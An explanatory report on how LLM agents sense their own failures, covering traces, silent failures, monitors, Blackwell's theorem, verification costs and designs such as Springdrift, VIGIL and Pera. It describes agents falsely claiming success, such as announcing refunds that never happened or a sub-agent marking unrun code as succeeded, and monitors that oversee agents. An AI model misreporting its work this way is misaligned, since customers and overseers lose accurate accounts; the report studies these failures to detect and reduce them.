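# How LLM agents detect their own failures, and whether sensing depth limits their performance

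## How an LLM agent works and how it fails

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. On its own it can answer a question, but it cannot look up an order, edit a file or send money. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools. It chooses an action, receives a result and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, search the web and operate desktop programs.

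The code around the model is the harness. It builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls, stores notes and ends the run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, adds that any score for "an agent" measures the model and harness together. When an agent misses its own failure, the model may have overlooked the evidence, or the harness may never have supplied any.

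### The loop and its trace

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give a compact notation for the loop. The user supplies a goal, g. The agent starts from an initial observation o₀, perhaps a customer's message or a screenshot. At step t the model may write out some reasoning rₜ. It then takes an action aₜ, and an observation oₜ comes back: a tool's reply, a web page, an error message. The time-ordered record of all this is the trace. Up to step t it reads

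τₜ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and the next action comes from the agent's policy π, the rule that turns a goal and a trace into a choice:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ)

The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same agent can act differently on the same trace. That distribution is conditioned only on the goal and the trace, which appear to the right of the bar. A fact about the world that never entered the trace therefore cannot affect the next action, unless the model knows it from training. An agent may still routinely check for problems, but it cannot respond to a failure that left no evidence in its trace.

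### The true state and the agent's view of it

The environment has its own state, separate from the trace. In customer service, this state is mostly a database of orders, payments and tickets. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly. The agent reads and changes it only through tool calls, and the replies to those calls are all it sees of the database.

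Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, draw the line more sharply, in a simulator for the customer-service agents of a food-delivery business. Write xₜ for the true business state. Leaving out the customer's own actions and the passage of time, the simulator works by two rules:

xₜ₊₁ = T(xₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ = O(xₜ)

The state changes only through T, and O gives the agent the part of the state that its queries have returned. A state query, such as an order lookup, gives the agent information without changing xₜ. A refund exists only if the system executed a valid refund action. If the agent writes that it has issued a refund, that statement does not change xₜ. The customer has a separate view, limited to what the screen displays.

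Their simulator also marks every request as executed, rejected under business rules or failed at the protocol level. Agents that work with real services often don't get such clear answers.

### A refund that never took effect

Suppose a customer asks for a refund because a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order (a₁) and reads that it qualifies (o₁). It calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount (a₂). The reply (o₂) looks normal, but the refund doesn't take effect and the database has no record of it. The agent tells the customer that $40 is on its way (a₃), and the run ends. Someone reading only the trace would think the complaint had been handled well.

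*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists four common faults in distributed systems that can cause this. A multi-step operation may complete only some of its steps, such as closing the ticket without sending the payment. A refund may fail because another process has changed the order since the agent last read it. The connection may time out after the server has started work, leaving the agent unable to tell whether the refund went through. A lookup may also keep returning the old record for a while after a refund succeeds. The last two faults can also cause the opposite error, where the agent retries a refund that has already gone through and pays the customer twice.

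### Errors, failures and false successes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the moment when the delivered service deviates from correct service. Duan and colleagues apply the last two terms to agents, where an error is a wrong state or step within a run and a failure is a run that ends without the task having been done.

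Judging whether a task is done requires a criterion, and that criterion can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

An error need not become a failure. Avižienis and colleagues explain that redundancy in the system may absorb the error, or the wrong part of the state may go unused or be overwritten in time. Agents can also notice and correct their errors. In one trace from Duan and colleagues, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site to resume the search. Duan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical shopping agent that flips back and forth between two product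 pages although it already has the facts it needs, then picks the right product without any sign that it diagnosed the error.

Agents often recover from their own errors. Duan and colleagues marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of web and desktop tasks, and the agents resolved 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. In 172 of those 725 cases, the trace showed no separate step in which the agent recognized the error. The count includes only errors that annotators could find in the traces, so it probably leaves out many like the missing refund. If the agent in the refund case had looked up the payment before replying, found nothing, and successfully issued the refund again, the run would have contained an error but no failure.

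A silent failure is one that raises no exception or error code. Researchers who study agents now mostly use the term this way, and it has that meaning in the rest of this report. Avižienis and colleagues use it in an older, nearly opposite sense that engineers may know, in which a system fails silently when it delivers no service at all. They call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

A false success is a failure that the agent reports as a success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted failed customer-service runs by the agent's closing message. A run was a false success if the agent claimed to have completed an action that had not taken place, and an honest failure if it admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a person. Some messages fit both descriptions or neither. False successes made up close to half of all failures on the shop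 and airline tasks.

The refund case is both a silent failure and a false success, but either can occur without the other. A tool may return a plain error and the agent may still announce success. Or the refund may fail without an error code, and the agent may write that it could not confirm the payment and is passing the case to a colleague. In experiments with faulty tools, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that how agents failed depended more on the type of fault than on the choice of model. Flat denials mostly led to honest failure, while faults that returned partial data led to invented answers in up to 38% of cases. After an honest failure, somebody can take up the case, whereas a false success closes it while the customer is still waiting for the money.

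### What could reveal the missing refund

The tool's reply is the easiest evidence to get, because it is already in the trace. It is often enough, since a failure such as a declined payment usually comes back as an error. But a reply can look correct and be wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter, to 15 public research APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a service). Eleven of them answered at least one mistake with the standard success code, HTTP 200, and a wrong or incomplete result. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) show how similar good and bad replies can look. They compare versions of a search for vice presidents at firms of a certain size, all of which returned the success code. The correct version returned 28,417 records.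 With "vice_president" in place of "vp", the search returned none. With a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size range.

Those cases are lookups, but actions that change the database, such as refunds, can also go wrong without an error. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found many failures in which the database ended up in a wrong state and no tool had returned an error. This is partly because the tools enforce only some of the rules. In τ-bench, as Yao and colleagues describe it, a tool returns an error if the payment method is unknown, but other rules, such as how many bags a passenger must pay for, exist only in the written policy. If the agent gets the number of paid bags wrong, the tool carries out the order and correctly reports that it has done so.

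The database is better evidence, because an agent that looks up the order after its refund call will normally see whether the order shows a refund. Dip and colleagues include this among the checks that any correct system should pass, since a read should return what the last write stored, but they did not test it. The lookup requires one more call, and the agent can still be misled if the record is out of date.

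A test compares the result with a criterion set in advance. τ-bench compares the final database with the one that correct handling would produce, and Anthropic sketches a refund task that passes only if the refund record has the status "processed". Such an external check does not depend on anything the agent wrote. In these two designs, however, it runs after the agent has stopped, which is too late for the agent to use the result to repair a failure. It also misses errors that don't affect what it compares. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit consent, which breaks the policy, and still pass.

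A customer can reveal only the failures they can see. In τ-bench, the simulated customer cannot see the tool calls, so if the agent wrongly says a refund is done, the customer has no grounds to object. A real customer might find out from a bank statement weeks later. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone-support domain in which the simulated customer has 15 tools for reading the state of a phone and 15 for changing it. If the agent says the mobile connection is repaired, this customer can check the phone and disagree.

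The remaining source of evidence is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next word. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list of the actions available on live web pages. In about a third of its 2,071 actions, the model named something that was not on the list. A probe could often predict this before the model had written anything. In the refund case, a probe might detect that the model is about to make a claim its trace does not support. It could not detect the status of the payment, because activations are computed from the prompt and the model's weights, and no observation had added that status to the prompt.

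### Sensing, memory and learning

Sensing means finding out what happened, memory means keeping that information, and learning means behaving differently later because of it. After the refund call, the agent senses the failure by looking up the payment and finding none. It remembers the failure if that finding is still available ten messages later, or when the customer returns next week. It learns from the failure if it looks up every refund from then on before announcing it.

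Designers can improve any one of these without changing the others. An agent with excellent memory and poor sensing would store the false record "refund issued" and repeat it to the customer the next week. Poor sensing also harms learning, since an agent that mistakes the lamp case for a success will draw the wrong lesson from it. This is why Jiang and colleagues have a separate model inspect conversations for failures, and have its judgments reviewed, before the agent's model trains on them.

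In running systems, the boundaries between observation, memory and learning are less clear. An observation enters the model's context window, the text it can read at one time, which also serves as short-term memory. Learning can happen without changing the model's weights, and van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for learning while the model is in use. A stored note that reads "look up refunds before confirming them" is a form of memory, but it is also learning because it changes what the agent does later. Sensing depth, roughly how much an agent can find out about its own actions, their effects and its errors, concerns only the information that reaches the agent.

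### Measuring how well a detector works

A monitor is a component that reads a run and estimates whether the run is failing. Suppose a monitor reads 100 finished runs, of which 20 failed. It flags 25 runs, and 15 of these are failures. Its precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15 of 25, or 60%. Its recall is the share of failures it flagged, 15 of 20, or 75%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare failures are. If the same monitor checks 820 runs, again with 20 failures, it still catches 15 of them and wrongly flags one successful run in eight. That produces 100 false alarms, so precision drops to 15 of 115, about 13%, while recall stays at 75%.

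Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone must choose a threshold above which a run is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one. For example, if two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The failed run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half, a perfect monitor reaches 1, and coin-flipping gives 0.5. The best early probe of Aghzal and colleagues scored 0.80, meaning it ranked an invented action above a valid one in four pairs out of five. AUROC does not change with the share of failures, so a monitor can have the same AUROC on the 100 runs and on the 820, even though most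 of its alarms on the larger set are false.

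## What sensing depth means and how it could limit performance

"Sensing depth" has no standard definition. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues has no heading for it, and covers how an agent monitors itself under metacognition, the psychologists' term for thinking about one's own thinking. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) comes closest to defining it. The paper gives an agent five scores, for how well it responds to context, stays consistent over time, combines its tools, changes strategy after feedback and monitors its own run. These scores measure how well an agent uses the information and tools it has, not what information it can get.

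The working definition here measures sensing depth, how much an agent can learn about its own actions, their effects and its errors, by four properties:

- **Coverage** is the share of actions, effects and errors that leave evidence the agent can reach. It is often low. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a 2026 survey, describes agents as observing their environment through "narrow, episodic windows", such as a single API response or screenshot.
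- **Detail** is how closely the evidence identifies what went wrong. "Card expired" has more of it than "error".
- **Frequency** is how often evidence reaches the agent during a run, which affects how long an error can go unnoticed.
- **Independence** is how far the evidence would stay the same whatever the agent believed or wrote.

The table ranks the possible evidence about the missing refund, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed.

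| Signal | Coverage | Detail | Frequency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's reply | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Order lookup | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Test of the final database | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Customer with a bank statement | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Probe on activations | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The test runs once and returns only a pass or a fail, while a lookup returns the amount and status of one order whenever the agent asks. The probe can run on every word the model writes. The tool's reply comes from the payment service, but it responds to the agent's request, so if the agent asked for the wrong amount, the reply will confirm that amount.

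These ranks are judgements about one case. A single number for depth would be misleading because no signal ranks first on every property and nobody has justified a set of weights. Upreti and colleagues similarly keep their five scores separate because two agents that solve the same number of tasks can fail on different ones. Here, one agent senses more deeply than another if it does at least as well on all four properties and better on at least one, so many pairs of agents cannot be ranked.

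### Tests, failure logs and critics

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. The test adds to a coding agent's sensing depth if the agent can run it while working, but not if an evaluator runs it after the agent has stopped. A test is much less independent when the agent wrote it, even if it is just as detailed. For example, if an agent misreads a request to round up as a request to round down, and then writes both the code and the test, the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

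A stored log of past failures is memory. An entry such as "refunds sometimes time out" may prompt the agent to look up the payment, but it doesn't show whether today's refund went through. However, reading a log that other programs update during the run, such as one where the payment service writes its errors, is a state query and counts as sensing.

The hardest case is a critic, a second model that reads the agent's history and comments on it. *Sentry* (2026) describes one such monitor, which inspects a window of recent steps and decides whether the agent needs help. The monitor looks for actions that the environment cannot execute, repetition, stalling, and assumptions that the observations don't support. All of these can be visible in a trace, but the missing refund is not, so a critic restricted to the trace has no better chance of learning about it than the agent had. Such a critic adds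 no sensing depth about the environment, though it may well notice evidence that the agent overlooked. A critic with its own access to the order database would add depth.

### Blackwell's result

Statistics has a precise version of the idea that deeper sensing should help. In *Comparison of Experiments*, David Blackwell (1951) studied a decision-maker who does not know the true state of the world but sees a signal whose probabilities depend on it. He called one source of signals more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second source are also attainable with the first.

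QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that fits the refund. Suppose an order page shows "paid", "pending" or "none", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if the refund went through, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if it didn't. A less informative page shows "fine" in place of "paid", "problem" in place of "none", and one or the other by coin flip in place of "pending". It therefore shows "fine" with probability 0.75 if the refund went through and 0.25 if it didn't.

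Anyone who can see the first page can imitate the second by flipping the coin, but nobody can reconstruct the first page from the second, because the second mixes the "pending" cases with the rest. In matrix form, with a row for each state and a column for each signal, the poorer source is ν = μQ, where μ is the richer source and Q holds the probabilities of turning each rich signal into each poor one. Statisticians call ν a garbling of μ. If the refund is equally likely to be missing or not before the agent checks, seeing "none" raises the probability that it is missing to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, while "problem" raises it only to 0.75. An agent that should reissue the refund only when this probability exceeds 0.8 can do so after seeing "none" on the first page, but never after seeing only the second page.

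Blackwell proved that if one source can be used to imitate another in this way, it is always at least as informative as the other. He proved the converse for two possible states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a more general proof. An ideal decision-maker therefore never does worse with a more informative source that costs nothing. It may do no better, for instance when every signal would lead it to the same action.

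The theorem also applies to the critic. A verdict computed from the trace is a garbling of the trace, so an ideal agent that had read its own trace would gain nothing from the verdict. When critics help, it is because the agent did not extract all the useful information from the trace on its own.

### Why a real agent can do worse with more

"Ideal" means that the decision-maker updates its beliefs by Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and then picks the action with the best expected result. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that the guarantee can easily fail otherwise. His example, applied here to the refund, has two actions. Issuing the refund again gains 20 if it is missing and loses 30 if it went through, while doing nothing scores 0. The agent should reissue the refund only if the probability that it is missing exceeds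 3/5. The agent initially puts that probability at 1/2.

Suppose one source moves the correct probability to 0 or 3/4, and a richer one moves it to 0, 5/8 or 7/8 with equal chances. An ideal agent earns 5 on average with either. An agent that underreacts might move its belief only half as far from 1/2 as it should. With the poorer source, it ends at 5/8 instead of 3/4, which is still above the threshold for acting, so it earns 5. With the richer source, the middle signal moves it only to 9/16, below the threshold, so it does nothing when it should act, and its average falls to about 4.58. Overreaction is more dangerous, because an agent that overreacts can do worse than with no information. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct belief in a fixed way, only Bayes' law ensures that more information never hurts and strictly helps in some decision.

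LLMs don't reliably follow Bayes' law. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that an LLM may choose different actions after two histories that differ in wording or order, even when both support exactly the same belief about the hidden state. They add a program outside the model that computes the probability of each hidden state and shows the model only those probabilities, not the raw history. On two test problems, agents with this program scored better than agents that read the history. This result is easier to obtain in a puzzle than in a shop, because someone has to supply the program with a correct model of how the environment behaves.

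Agents also have limited attention. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks succeeded on less than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer interaction history, even though the relevant information was still in the context window. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs than when it was elsewhere in a context of the same total length. A harness that prints the full database record after every call would increase coverage and detail, but it could also make the agent more likely to miss the line "refund: none".

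### When a check is worth its price

Blackwell's result assumes that gathering information uses no resources, whereas agents use time and tokens on lookups and tests. A small calculation shows when these checks are worthwhile. Suppose a refund fails with probability 0.3, and that an undetected failure carries a loss of 10, a check a loss of 1 and a redo a loss of 2. Suppose also, for now, that the check is perfect and the redo always works.

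Without a check, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. With one, it is 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. The agent pays for the check every time and for the redo in three cases out of ten, and saves 1.4 on average. For a general failure probability p, checking pays when

1 + 2p < 10p, that is, when p > 0.125.

If the refund tool fails only one time in twenty, the agent does better to trust it.

An imperfect check is worth running only when failures are more likely. If the check catches 70% of failures and never raises a false alarm, the expected loss at p = 0.3 is 2.32, and checking reduces the expected loss only when p is above about 0.18. Checks that use fewer resources are worth running even when failures are rarer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that a check that runs as code takes microseconds, while an LLM judge takes seconds and uses tokens. If the perfect check added 0.01 to the loss instead of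 1, it would be worth running whenever more than about one refund in 800 failed. *HALLMARK* (2026) found the same pattern in tools that look for false citations. LLM verifiers cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based ones, and were worth using mainly where false citations were common or a person later removed the false alarms.

A check is also useless when its result would not change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes this for an agent that can act on a remembered fact, abstain, or verify it first. If a mistake would be so harmful that the agent should abstain even after a reassuring check, it should abstain without checking. If the stakes are low enough that it should act whatever the check would show, it should act without checking. Similarly, if redoing a refund were harmless, the agent should skip the check when p exceeds 0.5, because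 redoing everything blindly would cost 2, which is less than checking would cost. But a second refund is not harmless if the first one went through.

Where one step builds on another, the source of the error matters as well. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of steps in which a check catches only errors inherited from earlier steps. Moving from one level of checking, v − 1, to the next, v, pays if

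κᵥ − κᵥ₋₁ ≤ λ(1 − g)μ(ρᵥ − ρᵥ₋₁).

The left side is the extra price of the upgrade. On the right, λ is the loss from a bad output, g the chance that the current step introduces an error, μ the chance that its input is already bad, and ρ the share of bad inputs that each level catches. Catching a bad input helps less when the step is likely to make an error anyway. With λ = 10, μ = 0.3 and a gain of 0.5 in the share caught, the upgrade is worth 1.35 if g is 0.1 but only 0.6 if g is 0.6.

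Models do not make this calculation well. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) let them pay to test a collaborator before relying on it, in 74 scenarios. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In one scenario, six of seven models bought a test that was informative but worth less than its price, which raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. That loss was small, but across the scenarios models got this opening decision wrong 28.2% of the time, far more often than they got later decisions wrong.

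### What it means for depth to limit performance

To say that sensing depth limits performance is to make a counterfactual claim: with the model, memory and budget fixed, deeper sensing would raise the share of tasks that the agent completes. Write d for the present depth and d⁺ for a greater one. The claim is that

P(success | d⁺, model, memory, budget) > P(success | d, model, memory, budget).

The budget includes what the agent uses for sensing. If richer feedback comes with twice as many steps, the extra steps may explain a higher score. Even if successful agents tend to have richer feedback, that doesn't show that sensing depth limits performance, because their developers may also have given them better models. Sensing depth can limit performance for one agent and set of tasks but not for another.

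*Bellman Language Models* (2026) addresses a closely related question with measurements from a simulated coding job with hidden variables. An LLM that chose each move took 32 to 33 minutes per task. A controller that tracked the probabilities of the hidden variables took about 27.9 minutes, and one that was given their values took 18.82. The LLM therefore lost at least four minutes by using the available information poorly, and having the missing information would have saved the probability-tracking controller about nine more. No available move could have revealed that information, so 18.82 minutes was not achievable in practice. A controller that treated the most likely hidden state as certain got stuck in loops and averaged 238.8 minutes. Claude wrote the simulation and also played the LLM in it, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to real coding work.

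### From signal to repair

Between an error and its repair lie four links. A signal of the error must be available, the agent must look at it, it must recognise the error, and it must repair it. The chance that all four hold is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(repair) = P(available) × P(looks | available) × P(recognises | looks) × P(repairs | recognises).

Each factor is the probability that a link holds, given that the earlier links held. If the four values were 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which are illustrative and not measured, their product would be 0.216. The agent would then repair about one error in five, even though three of the four links hold more than half the time.

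Making every signal available raises the result only to 0.27, whereas always looking would raise it to 0.432, twice the original figure. Perfect recognition would give 0.24 and perfect repair 0.36. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, and in this example that step is looking. Suppose 30% of runs contain one error, which ruins the task unless the agent repairs it, and all other runs succeed. Then the agent completes 76.5% of its tasks without any improvement, 78.1% with every signal available and 83.0% if it always looks.

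Whether sensing depth is what limits performance therefore depends on the other links. Of the four properties, coverage and independence mostly determine whether a true signal is available, while detail makes an error easier to recognise and repair. Whether the agent looks is partly its own choice, since an agent that never uses its order lookup has the same access as one that always does. If the harness runs the lookup after every refund, the agent no longer has that choice, which raises the frequency of the signal and the chance that the model sees it.

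Improving one link can also weaken another. If a harness makes every signal available but the added text lowers the agent's chance of looking at the right one from 0.5 to 0.4, the product is again 0.216, so the agent gains nothing.

Evidence can be lost before the model can look at it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) treats the text the model sees as the output of a pipeline that loses information along the way. When the agent could get the lost information another way, it did more work but was no less accurate. Looking is easier to measure when the environment separates it from acting, as in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), where one set of calls only returns information. The closest measure of the later links so far comes from the traces of Duan and colleagues, in which agents resolved 52% of marked errors, although they fixed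 some of them without first recognizing them.

### Monitoring and control

The distinction between recognising an error and repairing it is older than LLMs. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a study of how people manage their own learning, divides a mind into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of that work. Information flows up to the meta-level through monitoring, and control flows back down to start, continue or stop an activity. Control gives the meta-level no information, so the meta-level needs monitoring as a separate component. A mechanism can also be "spylike", with information about a system but no power over it.

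In one experiment, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items. The students had full control over their study time but used it badly, as one would expect if they had misjudged what they had learned.

LLM agents, by contrast, often fail to use information they already have. Upreti and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that models can have signals about their own reliability and still not use them to choose actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap inside three open models. In one task, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells, with the cells it had already seen kept in memory. The researchers trained a probe to predict the best move, given the map so far, from the model's activations.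 In 34% to 58% of the situations they tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move and the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move and the probe did not identify it. In a simulated web shop, the probe picked the better of two products while the model chose the worse one in 40% to 44% of cases.

A probe that can read the better move does not prove that the model knows it in the ordinary sense, since the researchers trained the probe on the right answers. But when they used the probe's readings to decide how to adjust the largest model's activations as it shopped, the model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. More observations would have been the wrong remedy for those errors, because the model already had the information it needed.

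## Architectures for self-observation compared with memory and learning designs

Since the early 2000s, engineers have built software that adapts itself through a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. A manager program watches another program that does the work. Suppose a web shop should answer every request within two seconds. The manager measures the response times, finds they have risen to three seconds, plans to add a server, and adds it. Its next measurements show whether the extra server helped. The steps share a store of knowledge, in this case the two-second target and a list of spare servers.

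A stopwatch gives the same reading whatever the shop's own code reports, so this manager gets an independent signal with little effort. With an agent, the manager usually needs to measure whether the agent did the task, and the easiest reading to get is the agent's own account. Springdrift, VIGIL and Pera, recent designs that apply the loop to LLM agents, differ mainly in where their readings come from and who acts on them.

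### Springdrift's status block

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program that keeps one agent running for weeks, across chat, email and scheduled jobs. Most agents learn about their own condition only by calling a diagnostic tool, which takes tokens and turns. Brady points out that this is circular, because the agent must decide to check before it has the information that would show whether checking is worthwhile. Springdrift gives the agent that information automatically.

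It works in cycles, each running from an incoming message to the reply. At the start of each cycle, a component called the Curator reads the system's live state and the log of earlier cycles. Ordinary code turns these into a block of structured text, the "sensorium", without calling a model or a tool. The Curator puts the block into the prompt and never cuts it, even when it drops other material for length. The model reads the block along with the message and decides what to do. After the reply, a component called the Archivist has a model write down what worked and what failed, then convert that into a log entry for later cycles.

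The block shows the time, the source of the message, overdue jobs, planned tasks and the progress of sub-agents, which handle work the main agent delegates. It also includes performance signals: the recent success rate, the trend in costs, recent failures, how often the agent found a relevant past case, and how unfamiliar the new message is. The current version computes these signals from the permanent log. An earlier version counted only events since the last restart, so its samples were small and its figures noisy.

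These signals reach the model in every cycle, so their frequency is high, but their independence varies. The clock and the job queue are independent of the model, while the success rate comes from log entries that a model wrote. In one episode, the agent reviewed five jobs it had given to its coding sub-agent. Four were marked "succeeded" although the sub-agent had only written about the code and never run any, so a success rate based on such labels would be too high.

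Springdrift also computes five scores named after emotions, such as desperation and confidence, from counts of failed calls, retries and rejected outputs. Brady doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. Confidence, on a scale up to 100, is

40 × (past-case hit rate) + 40 × (recent success rate) + 20 × (tool success rate).

The scores respond well to obvious faults. On 5 April 2026, a bug made a safety filter reject every reply, even single words, and the desperation score rose from 0 to 80% within two cycles. In the missing refund case, however, the tool call counts as a success, so an agent with a matching past case and a clean record would score 100 on confidence. Brady admits a limitation of this kind. The scores come from outward behaviour, so an agent that is under pressure but still produces clean output shows normal values. Brady thinks the pressure matters most in such cases.

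The agent itself usually acts on the block. It can narrow the task, stop to diagnose the problem or ask its operator. A separate observer looks for patterns across cycles, such as repeated rejections, and can tighten the safety thresholds, pause the agent or alert the operator. Brady removed an earlier link between the emotion scores and those thresholds because it might have let an agent under pressure loosen its own checks.

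The evidence comes from one copy of the system, with one operator, over 23 days. Brady picked five episodes to show what the design makes possible. In one, the agent saw that its log listed several cycles as "pending" with no tokens used. It inspected them, found completed tool calls and diagnosed the cause as a missing final step in the logging code. But Brady never compared the agent with an otherwise identical one without the block, so nobody knows how much the block contributed, or whether it helps the agent complete more tasks.

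### VIGIL's second program

*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) uses a separate program to observe the agent. The program reads the agent's log afterwards and takes no part in the user's tasks.

The program begins a pass by loading up to 500 logged events, typically from the last 24 hours. Fixed rules then score each event with an emotion label and an intensity between 0 and 1. A success becomes relief, a delay becomes anxiety, and a failure with a three-minute delay might become frustration at 0.9. The intensity halves every 12 hours, so 0.9 falls to 0.45 after half a day and about 0.23 after a full day. The program then sorts the results into strengths, opportunities and failures, counting frustration or anxiety of at least 0.4 as a failure.

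The program uses this diagnosis to propose new text for one marked section of the agent's prompt and a patch for its code. If a change would alter even one byte of the part of the prompt that defines the agent's identity, the program abandons it. The program saves the patch to a file for review and does not modify the running agent.

Cruz tested this on a reminder agent built for the purpose, using a log of 12 events. The agent announced "Reminder set" as soon as it sent each request, but the service's receipt arrived 97 seconds later on average. Although nothing crashed, VIGIL flagged the early announcements and proposed that the agent wait for the receipt. All 12 announcements were premature before the changes, and none were afterwards. The average delay also fell from 97 seconds to 8, which is harder to explain because waiting for a receipt doesn't make a service faster.

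The premature reminder resembles the refund that never took effect. VIGIL caught it because the log contained the receipts and their times. If the log had held only normal-looking replies and the agent's own announcements, the same rules would have recorded relief. VIGIL's sensing depth is therefore limited by what someone chooses to log.

Cruz also presents the case as self-repair. When VIGIL's own diagnostic tool crashed during the test, VIGIL identified the faulty function call and suggested a correction. Somebody then applied it by hand, although Cruz later writes that no outside intervention was necessary. VIGIL can fairly be said to monitor, analyse and plan, and to leave the last step of the old loop to a person or to a pipeline that applies patches.

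### Pera and the broken expense procedure

Pera is a blueprint for agents that serve the same people for months. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of such an agent into episodic tasks, such as filing one expense report, and lifecycle tasks, such as keeping the procedure for filing reports working. An ordinary agent observes only what its current task requires, so if a website changes between tasks, the agent will not find out until a later task fails.

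Dou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a stored procedure for submitting expense reports. The reporting website changes its interface, and submissions begin to fail. During the run, the agent treats a failed click as an ordinary observation and may simply try again. In Pera, a sensor also captures the failure as a signal, and a signal processor compares it with other signals. One failed submission proves little, but several in a row after a redesign suggest that the procedure is obsolete, and the processor then passes on a description of the problem.

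The control plane, the part of Pera that decides on maintenance, now creates a lifecycle task. The task includes the failed traces, the current procedure, and instructions to inspect the new interface and revise the procedure. To complete the task, the agent must return the revised procedure with a trace in which a test report went through. A fresh run of the agent does this work and keeps the old version in case the new one fails.

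Even after the agent completes the task, its revised procedure replaces the stored one only if it passes a review. The control plane replays the revision on the types of report that worked before the redesign. Suppose the agent tested its revision on a restaurant bill, and the revision always fills in a field for the restaurant's name. The revision would meet the completion criterion but fail the replay on a mileage claim.

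The steps closely match monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with a review added at the end. Dou and colleagues cite *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), an early article on self-managing software, as background for this part of the design. The review improves on VIGIL's single before-and-after run because it checks whether anything that used to work has broken.

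The process still starts from submissions that visibly fail. If the redesigned site accepted the reports but dropped the attached receipts, every submission would look successful and there would be no signal to start the process. Pera allows the control plane to add a sensor, such as one that checks whether the reimbursement was paid, but something would first have to show that the sensor was needed. Dou and colleagues present Pera as a conceptual framework with worked examples. They did not build it or measure its effect on any task.

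### Designs built around memory

Memory designs start working after a run ends. Many derive from Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Nakayashiki describes it in *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the model writes a reflection on what went wrong after a failed attempt and stores it to read before later attempts. Without some feedback that the attempt failed, the model has nothing to reflect on.

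*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a stream of different tasks. When a new task arrives, the system searches its memory for the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. After the run, an LLM judge reads the request and the trace and labels the run a success or a failure, without access to the right answer. A model then writes new lessons, describing strategies to repeat if the run was labeled a success or pitfalls to avoid if it was labeled a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a content section, and the system simply adds it to memory.

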